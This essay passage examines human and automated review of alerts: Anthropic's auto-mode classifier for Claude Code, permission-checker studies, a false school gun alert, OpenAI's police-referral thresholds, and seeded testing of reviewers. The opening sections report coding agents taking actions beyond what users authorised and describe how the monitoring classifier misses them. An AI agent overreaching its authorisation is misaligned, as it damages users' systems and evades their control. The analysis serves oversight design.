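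Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, like ordinary users of Claude Code, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command and so had some ability to tell the two apart. They had no such ability if they refused harmless commands as often as dangerous ones, 14% of the time.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to justify making it the default. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Someone who seldom uses a command line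 might not recognise a dangerous command however long they looked at it.

These flaws could explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but only a very large bias could explain all of it. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

In a second comparison, a model graded the harm in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence, because people may choose manual approval when their work is riskier. The percentages also don't apply to sessions in general, since nearly all sessions presumably aren't flagged.

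### How the two-stage classifier works

Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode. As the company first described it in March, the software allows some actions without a check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. A language model checks the rest in two stages. It first gives only a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons through the case before making a final decision.

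| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, and the second from 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions overreach. The quick filter alone would block about 9 of them, along with 850 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier would block about 8 overreaching actions and 40 harmless ones. The second stage would therefore let one more overreaching action through but prevent about 810 needless blocks, raising the share of blocks that are justified from 1% to 17%. Each needless block also does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task without interrupting the user.

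The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also withholds the results of earlier commands, so the classifier may be unable to tell whose job a command such as "cancel job abc123" would stop.

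### When nobody has stated the limits

Consent is even harder to judge when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old experiment files without being told whose.

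| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. These results are much worse than the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but the commands there were clearly dangerous. Here, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

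Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the limits of what the agent could do, for example that it could delete only files belonging to a named user and project. When the checkers judged the same actions again, the share of out-of-scope actions they approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

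The best argument for asking a person is that whoever wrote the request knows whose files they meant, while a classifier can only infer it. This also suggests asking at the start, because writing one sentence about the limits takes less effort than judging dozens of commands against unwritten ones. The sentences in this experiment were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users will forget some limits, so an agent that is unsure should ask about them before it acts.

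### What still goes to a person

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283. After the classifier blocks an action, the agent may ask the user for approval instead of trying another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is sensible, since repeated blocks may mean that the agent keeps attempting something the user didn't authorise. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

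Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. A classifier that misses between one in ten and one in six dangerous commands may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a lost afternoon's work, but much less so when one miss could erase a company's customer records. High-stakes changes are also usually rare enough for someone to examine each one carefully.

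Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software firm Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

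A user who leaves auto mode gives up the classifier's check. If they then reviewed commands as the 1,053 testers did, they would lose far more than they gained. It would be safer to require approval from both the classifier and a person for high-stakes commands, and to show the person what the command will change, whether the change can be undone and what limits the user originally set.

Even that leaves some risk, since people in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 24% of unsafe requests with the clearest prompt. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An agent with no password for the customer database cannot erase it, even if the classifier and the user both approve the command.

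## Handing the decision to the people who act

A reviewer's judgement prevents harm only if the people who act know about it and follow it. In October 2025, reviewers for a Maryland school system rejected a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police arrived 17 minutes later. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers banned a ChatGPT user whom its software had flagged, but the company did not tell the police. According to Canadian police, that user killed eight people the following February.

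### The false alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in security camera video. The software maker's staff screen its flags and forward some to the school system, where safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

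On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged something in his hand.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
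| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* quotes Allen as saying that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. His grandfather told The Baltimore Banner the following month that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

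The Banner also reports the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose office investigated after several complaints. The alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators concluded that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds.

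The principal took the alert seriously and examined the picture closely, so this was not alert fatigue. Her attention to the alert made the cancellation easier to miss. Being better at recognizing guns might not have helped her, since Omnilert's own staff had looked at the alert and forwarded it. She needed to know that the people responsible for the decision had already made it.

The police could also have stopped the response. Someone from their own department had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it to the school's officer. The officer told the precinct, and apparently nobody checked whether the alert was still active. When the first patrol car set off, it was responding to a report of a person with a weapon that was based on an unverified image.

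School officials told investigators that administrators had attended training in person before the system went live. The investigators could not confirm this, because they received no attendance logs. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training.

Principals also get little practice judging alerts. Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, spread over about 165 schools. If the total were 5,000, a typical principal would have seen about 30 in two years, while the central office would have seen all of them.

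The inspector general recommended training executive staff and police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

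The inspector general found no bias in the software, because it looks for objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black. His grandfather still believes that race played a part, and doubts that the principal would have reported white students. The finding doesn't settle either point. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, as OpenAI's image classifier does, and only comparing error rates between groups would reveal this. Examining the software also can't explain a principal's decision.

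Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports their allegations that officers ordered all four to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. The students still have to prove these claims in court. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review.

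### What Omnilert's figures measure

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would produce about 400 alerts for school staff and fewer than four calls to the police.

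The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, citing the inspector general's investigation. But as Matthews points out, an alert can be justified even when police aren't needed. Some of the alerts were for replica weapons, and others were for objects that deserved a closer look. A camera might also correctly detect the gun on a school police officer's belt.

The share of alerts that were true depends on what the alerts were for, as with the sepsis alerts in San Diego. At least as many alerts must have justified some action as required the police, but the published figures don't show how many more.

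A forwarded alert is far too weak as evidence to justify an armed response before someone has checked it. If the software did display a 90% probability at Kenwood, that number was probably badly misleading, unless alerts with such high scores were much more reliable than the rest.

Neither figure measures missed guns. The 96% that the monitoring service removed might have included a real gun, and school staff might have wrongly cancelled an alert about one. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that the software was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. That claim is also unproven. Raising the software's threshold in response to the Kenwood case would risk more misses, and it would not stop a principal from passing along an alert that reviewers had cancelled.

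### OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Police allege that the attacker killed eight people and injured about 25 before committing suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gives the company's account of its earlier review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time.

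The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* adds details from the Wall Street Journal. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it.

The detector had therefore worked, and the reviewers had not ignored its alert. The result depended on a threshold that required violence to be both "credible" (likely to happen) and "imminent" (likely to happen soon). Someone likely to attack in eight months would meet the first condition but not the second.

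The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI's staff could see only the person's conversations, and most people who write about shootings never commit one. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack in February.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after police released the attacker's name. It then gave that account to the police.

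OpenAI has since changed its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic reviews of its automated detectors' thresholds. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

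The standard for police referrals has changed less than the evidence required to meet it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still reserves referrals for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The decision to refer therefore depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "imminent" when a user gives no date.

OpenAI began revising the criteria "several months" before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, which was probably before the attack. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts that the company had already banned. An organisation that lowers a threshold should also apply the new one to recently closed cases, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

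### Arguments over a lower threshold for calling the police

Police can combine a worrying conversation with facts that an AI company cannot see, such as whether the user owns guns or has threatened someone before. A conversation that is weak evidence by itself might alarm an officer who already knows the household. Early referrals also leave time for a visit or an offer of treatment, before an emergency response is the only option. And because an attack does so much more harm than a needless visit, a threshold that weighs those harms can favour referring someone who will probably never hurt anyone.

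But people who plan attacks are rare, so a lower threshold could expose many harmless users to the police. Suppose that reviewers examine 50,000 flagged accounts in three months, and 500 belong to people planning serious violence. The numbers in this table are only an illustration.

| Threshold | Dangerous users referred, out of 500 | Harmless users referred, out of 49,500 | Share of referrals that are right |
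|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 (80%) | 495 (1%) | 45% |
| Looser | 450 (90%) | 2,475 (5%) | 15% |

The looser threshold refers 50 more dangerous people and 1,980 more harmless ones, or about 40 harmless people for each dangerous one. Only 2.5% of the additional referrals are correct, which the 15% average doesn't show.

Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do with a referral. A good chance of preventing a murder might justify forty polite visits, but it would not justify forty armed raids, because some could end in a death. OpenAI chooses the threshold but doesn't control how the police respond, so it has to consider the harsher responses too. Police officers who receive many weak referrals could also start to ignore them, which would move the alert fatigue from OpenAI to the police.

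A lower threshold for referring users to the police would also affect users who are never referred. People use ChatGPT to write crime fiction, vent anger and describe violent thoughts that frighten them. If they expect the police to read what they write, some will stop, including people whom the chatbot would have encouraged to get help. OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the flagged ones, as supporters of a lower threshold can point out, but an employee who reads a conversation and closes the case affects the user much less than a police file or a visit from officers would.

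A referral can have serious consequences. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

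The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for something he would never have done. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators would have found it harder to tell whether he was making a plan, answering a question or continuing a story. Including the replies would reveal more of a private conversation, but a partial record that misleads the police could do the user more harm.

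The case for a lower threshold is strongest when the next step is mild. OpenAI could investigate more accounts internally without referring more of them, and it could ask the police for a welfare visit on weaker evidence than an emergency response would require. It already investigates some cases more deeply, using structured criteria, before deciding whether to refer them. Lower thresholds for these steps help only if the company has enough investigators and the police treat a request for a visit differently from an emergency.

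### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo notes that the announcement did not include the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, an earlier figure for comparison, or the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few without knowing how many cases were reviewed and how many referrals proved mistaken. Reviewers might have referred most of the cases they examined or one in a thousand, and the police might have found a real danger in 180 of the referrals or in 20. Even a rise from earlier quarters would be hard to interpret, since it could come from a lower threshold, better detection, more users or more violence.

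OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about the Brazilian farmer, whom the authorities released on 13 August after 54 days. They must have detained him around 20 June, before the quarter began, so at least one of the two cases was not among the 200 referrals. Even if both had been, two cases would be weak evidence about 200 referrals.

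Judging the referrals properly would require knowing how many accounts were flagged, reviewed and referred, learning what the police found, and rechecking a sample of the accounts that reviewers decided not to refer. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because if an officer visits someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the person may never have been dangerous.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

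The size of the review team also matters. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a "small team" that reviews conversations about harming others and can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

A lower threshold would add to that work, because borderline cases take longer to judge. In the illustration above, reading 50,000 accounts for ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, which is about three months of full-time work for 17 people. If the team had only five people, most accounts would go unread, and the threshold would make no difference to the users behind them.

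### One owner and one live status

For every alert, one named person on duty should decide what happens next. Baltimore County had given the decision to its central safety staff, but any other recipient could still set off a police response by passing the picture on. The procedure therefore also has to specify what everyone else may do.

A workable rule for a school is that only the owner may call the police because of a camera alert. Anyone who sees a gun directly, or has other new evidence, should call them at once. A principal who has seen only the alert and disagrees with a cancellation should be able to ask the owner to look again and get an answer within a minute or two.

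The owner's job continues after the first decision. When OpenAI bans someone for violent content without telling the police, somebody should be assigned to look for new accounts and to reconsider the referral if more evidence appears. Employees who disagree with a decision not to refer should know who can review it. Where the rules require two people to confirm an alert, the owner should make sure both have answered before anyone acts.

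An organisation with one alert owner needs a deputy, because the owner may be asleep or dealing with another alert. The deputy should make it clear when they take over, so that two people don't make opposite decisions at the same time.

Everyone should also see the same live status. Each alert could have one page showing whether it is awaiting review, confirmed or cancelled, who decided and when. Messages should link to that page instead of including their own copy of the image. At Kenwood, the cancellation came as a separate text message, which the principal overlooked while she was looking at the image. A large "CANCELLED" across the image, visible at any zoom, would have been much harder to miss.

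A screenshot shows only the status an alert had when the screenshot was taken, so the person sending officers should look up the current status first. This takes a few seconds and works even if everyone earlier in the chain has missed the cancellation.

### Cancellations that reach everyone

A cancellation should reach everyone who received the alert and everyone they told about it. The software has no record of a phone call or a forwarded screenshot, so staff should pass alerts on within the system where possible. If someone has opened an alert but hasn't acknowledged its cancellation, the owner or a colleague should phone them. If officers are already on their way, the owner also has to make sure the dispatcher tells them the alert was cancelled.

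Reducing the number of recipients makes this easier. Suppose that 12 people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly passing on a cancelled one. Over 3,000 cancelled alerts, that would produce between three and four mistaken reports on average. Halving the number of recipients would halve that average.

The argument for alerting more people is that a principal may need to lock the doors before the central office finishes its review. At Kenwood that review took up to two minutes, a long time during a shooting. A school could therefore alert the principal immediately so that they can take local precautions, and tell most of the others only after the owner has validated the alert. Most of those 15 people would then not have received the alert about the bag of Doritos.

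### When nobody answers

The principal tried to reach safety staff. In its update after the incident, Baltimore County Public Schools told administrators with concerns to contact either of two senior officials directly, but it didn't say what to do if neither answers. A principal who sees what looks like a gun and can't reach anyone will understandably call the police.

A procedure should state how long the owner has to respond, who takes over after that, and what happens if the deputy doesn't answer either. That default should depend on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more harm. An AI agent that gets no answer to its request to delete a database should leave the database alone, but a nurse should go to the bedside if nobody answers an alert about a patient who may be deteriorating.

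Doing nothing is a dangerous default for a gun alert, but so is an armed response when fewer than one alert in a hundred requires the police. A sensible middle course would be for staff to keep students away from the area while someone checks the live camera. If they still can't confirm or rule out a gun, they could tell the police that it is an unverified camera alert and that nobody at the school has seen a gun.

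If reviewers never reach a flagged conversation, OpenAI makes no referral by default, even if nobody chose that default. The outcome is the same as if someone had read the conversation and dismissed it. A review team should set a maximum waiting time for each level of risk and pass overdue cases to someone on call. It should also count the flags that nobody read in time and report them separately from those that reviewers dismissed.

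### Reversible steps first

When the principal reported the alert, the image was 13 minutes old. Someone could have looked at the live camera, or phoned a coach to ask what the students on the benches were holding. Either would have taken a minute or two and could have provided better evidence than the original image.

If a gun might be real, the police can drive towards the school while staff check, and easily turn back if the owner cancels the alert. But officers cannot undo drawing their guns on a teenager. They need to know that the alert is unverified, and someone has to keep them informed on the way.

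Reversible steps have drawbacks too. A lockdown frightens children, and banning an account warns the user and may send them to another account or another company's chatbot. If a threat is credible and imminent, OpenAI should call the police immediately instead of trying milder steps first.

OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, so it can restore an account that it banned by mistake. It cannot take back a police referral in the same way, and the person referred may not know about it. The company should therefore be able to send a correction to every agency that received the referral. The direct contacts it has promised Canadian police could carry these corrections, but in the Brazilian case a correction would have had to pass through the FBI and the justice ministry to reach the officers holding the man.

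Whoever hands over an alert should report what the evidence is, how old it is, who has checked it and what is still unconfirmed. An accurate report from Kenwood at 7:17 p.m. would have been that software had flagged an object in a student's hand 13 minutes earlier and that safety staff had since cancelled the alert.

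## Testing whether reviewers and alerts still work

Reviewers who catch most true alerts in their first month may catch far fewer a year later. The organisation may not notice, because a wrongly dismissed alert looks like any other closed case. Automatically collected figures, such as the approval rate, don't show how many true alerts reviewers catch, so the organisation has to test for that. It also has to test whether alerts do any good when reviewers handle them well.

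### What the routine measures can show

| Measure | What it can reveal | How to meet a target without better checking |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the alerts or in how people treat them | Approve or refuse as many as the target requires |
| Time per decision | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the evidence | Leave the alert open while doing something else |
| Agreement between reviewers | Cases that the instructions leave unclear | Copy the first reviewer, or dismiss nearly everything |
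| Share of overrides that experts judge appropriate | Whether reviewers are dismissing true alerts | Dismiss only obvious false alarms and accept the rest |
| Outcomes, such as deaths | Whether the whole arrangement helps | Record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate |

The approval rate depends on the alerts as well as the reviewers, so a sudden change is a reason to examine a sample but doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic could measure how often its 1,053 testers missed dangerous commands because it had planted those commands.

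Time per decision can show that a reviewer didn't check an alert properly, but it can't confirm that they did. For example, if guards must watch ten seconds of video before accepting an alert, a guard who accepts one after three seconds has broken the rules.

Reviewers can agree on most alerts by chance when true alerts are rare. Suppose two reviewers each accept a random 4% of alerts. They will agree on 92% of them (0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04) but will each catch only 4% of the true ones. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the reviewers' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for these two reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always agree. Kappa can still be high when reviewers make the same mistakes, such as when two examiners are fooled by the same pair of similar faces.

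Experts can judge whether overrides were appropriate, but a high rate of appropriate overrides can mislead when few alerts are true. The guard, for example, would be right 96% of the time by dismissing every alert unread. An audit should therefore cover accepted alerts too.

Outcomes matter most, but detecting a change in them takes many cases. Researchers running a trial of kidney-injury alerts, described below, calculated that they needed 2,512 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5% to 19.6%. Death rates also depend on which patients the hospital counts. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 100 of them die. If a new alert leads doctors to record another 250 mild cases, of whom 5 die, the death rate falls from 10% to 8.4% without the alert saving anyone.

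### Running a seeded test

A seeded test measures directly how many true alerts reviewers catch. The organisation first needs realistic cases with known answers, such as old camera clips of real handguns that the current reviewers haven't seen. The set should include hard cases, because everyone will score well on obvious ones. It should also include false alarms, or a reviewer who accepts everything will get a perfect score. The surrounding evidence has to match the clip too, because a guard who checks the live camera and sees an empty corridor will know that the clip is a test.

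More frequent tests give results sooner, but they take up more of reviewers' time and make true alerts more common. In the worked example, reviewers receive 209 alerts a day, 9 of them true. At one seeded true alert a day, collecting 40 results would take 40 days. At ten a day it would take only four, but the share of true alerts would double. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the score would overstate how well reviewers do on days without tests. Tests should also come at random times, so that reviewers can't be careful only when they expect one.

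A seeded test must not send armed police to a school or antibiotics to a patient. The software should identify the alert as a test as soon as the reviewer decides, and block any order or message that the decision would have triggered. It can't block a phone call like the one that brought police to Kenwood High School, so only the designated reviewers should receive seeded gun alerts, and a supervisor who knows about the test should be ready to stop a response. In a hospital, a fictional patient is safer than false readings in a real patient's chart, where another doctor might act on them. Reviewers should treat every alert as real until the software identifies it as a test, because someone who assumes an alert is a test could dismiss a real gun.

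Reviewers should get the correct answer immediately after each test and see what they overlooked, since they may never learn what they missed in ordinary work. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors in AI outputs and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. The feedback should also cover false alarms that reviewers accepted, so they don't learn to accept everything.

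### Projected threats in airport baggage

Many airports already run seeded tests through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener finds the object and gives feedback. EU rules require screeners at many airports who score below a minimum to take more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

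The projected images are often unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of them from one European airport, and the screeners rated 34% as unrealistic. In some, the object seemed to float at an odd angle or pass through a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. The share rated unrealistic was 65% when the software had placed the object among loose items in a tray and 8% when the object was in a bag.

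Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to catch a smaller share of real threats, because unrealistic images should generally be easier to spot. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more projected threats also do better in certification tests.

It is less certain that projected threats make screeners better at finding real ones. They might, because screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. Riz à Porta and colleagues make this argument but did not compare screeners who see projected threats with screeners who don't.

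Some support comes from a 2007 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which volunteers searched simulated luggage. Brief periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped them keep finding targets after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The practice made them more willing to report a target, so it would probably also cause more false alarms.

An airport could test the benefit by randomly varying how many projected threats each screener sees, then having undercover staff carry test weapons through in real bags. Scoring screeners on projected threats alone would not establish the benefit, because those who see more of them may only get better at recognising projected images.

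### How much a small sample can show

If a reviewer catches 36 of 40 seeded cases (90%), the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 77% to 96%. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would score 36 or better about one time in 13. Measuring a 90% catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases. A team can collect that many much sooner than one person can, so seeded tests are better for judging teams than for ranking individuals. The interval also accounts only for chance, so if the test cases are easier than real ones, the true catch rate could be below 77%.

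Auditing dismissed alerts requires even larger samples. Suppose reviewers dismissed 20,000 alerts last year, and an expert rechecks 300 of them at random and finds no missed cases. If 1% of the dismissals were wrong, the expert would have had about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰). The audit therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, or 200 missed cases. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

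How serious 200 missed cases would be depends on how many true alerts reviewers accepted. If they accepted 200 that year, they may have caught all of the true alerts or only half. Lowering the limit to 20 missed cases would take about 3,000 checks that find no errors. The expert can work more efficiently by checking more of the dismissals that seem most likely to be wrong, such as those with high scores, and then weighting the results to represent all 20,000.

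Seeded tests and audits of dismissals don't find cases that the detector never flagged. To find those, the organisation has to examine a sample of unflagged cases, or start from known harm and check whether there was an alert.

### Rotation, breaks and training

The evidence for giving reviewers breaks is stronger when they are busy. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In a four-month field study published in 2023, Daniela Buser and colleagues had 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time. The share of projected threats they caught stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When it was high, they sped up and caught a smaller share as time went on. Reviewers with a long queue therefore probably need breaks more than those with a short one, and shortening the queue might help as much as a break.

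In Skitka's experiments, lectures on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Practice with feedback looks more promising, though Wolfe's study, which supports it, tested volunteers in a laboratory.

The case for rotating reviewers rests on practitioners' opinion. Coney advises rotating AI reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and occasionally bringing in outside experts, because familiarity makes reviewers complacent. This is plausible, but American Banker cites no trial of these measures. Rotation can also do harm, because new reviewers don't know a system's usual false alarms.

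An organisation could test rotation by using it in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the share of seeded cases reviewers catch with and without it. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 seeded cases under each condition.

### The trial of kidney-injury alerts

An accurate alert can fail to help the patient even when a clinician reads it. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms and doctors often overlook it, but it can be detected with a routine blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced automatic alerts for it, assuming that they would help.

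*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of these alerts on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a patient's blood tests met the standard definition of acute kidney injury, software randomly determined whether clinicians would see a pop-up when they opened the chart. Laboratory errors caused only 11 patients to be wrongly identified as having the condition, so almost every alert was correct.

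Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. Clinicians had evidently noticed the alerts, because they ordered intravenous fluids for 38% of patients with alerts and 35% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63% respectively.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients with alerts (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of the 386 without (8.6%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 58% higher with alerts (95% confidence interval 8% to 131%). At the four teaching hospitals, the risk was 15% lower with alerts, which could be due to chance.

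Before alerts began at those two hospitals, the researchers had already planned to compare hospitals, and the death rate there among patients without alerts matched the rate in the two years before the trial. Both facts make the result harder to dismiss. But the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only afterwards. The increase also amounts to one extra death for every 14 patients with alerts, which is a very large effect for a pop-up that changed care so little.

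Extra fluids did not explain the deaths, nor did the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or led them to give unnecessary treatment. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, and chance probably explains at least part of it.

### Later trials with more specific advice

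Later trials added guidance on what to do in response to alerts. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested alerts that prompted clinicians to stop drugs that may harm the kidneys. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, sent alerts with general treatment advice to clinicians' phones at a hospital in Nanjing. Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, had a physician and a pharmacist review each alert and write advice for that patient within an hour.

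| Trial | Patients | Change in care, with v without the alert or advice | Result for patients, with v without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, drug alerts | 5,060 | Stopped a listed drug: 61.1% v 55.9% | Worse injury, dialysis or death: 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,208 | Gave new intravenous fluids: 82.6% v 61.8% | Died in hospital: 19.9% v 17.7% |
| Aklilu and colleagues | 4,003 | Carried out a recommendation: 33.8% v 24.3% | Worse injury, dialysis or death: 19.8% v 18.4% |

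All the changes in care were statistically significant, but none of the results for patients were.

In Nanjing, the alert also raised the share of patients with a urine test from 13% to 36%, and the share with a recorded diagnosis from 27% to 50%. A hospital that judged the alert by those figures would have called it a success. If the hospital had then compared death rates among recorded cases before and after the alert was introduced, the extra diagnoses could have misled it again.

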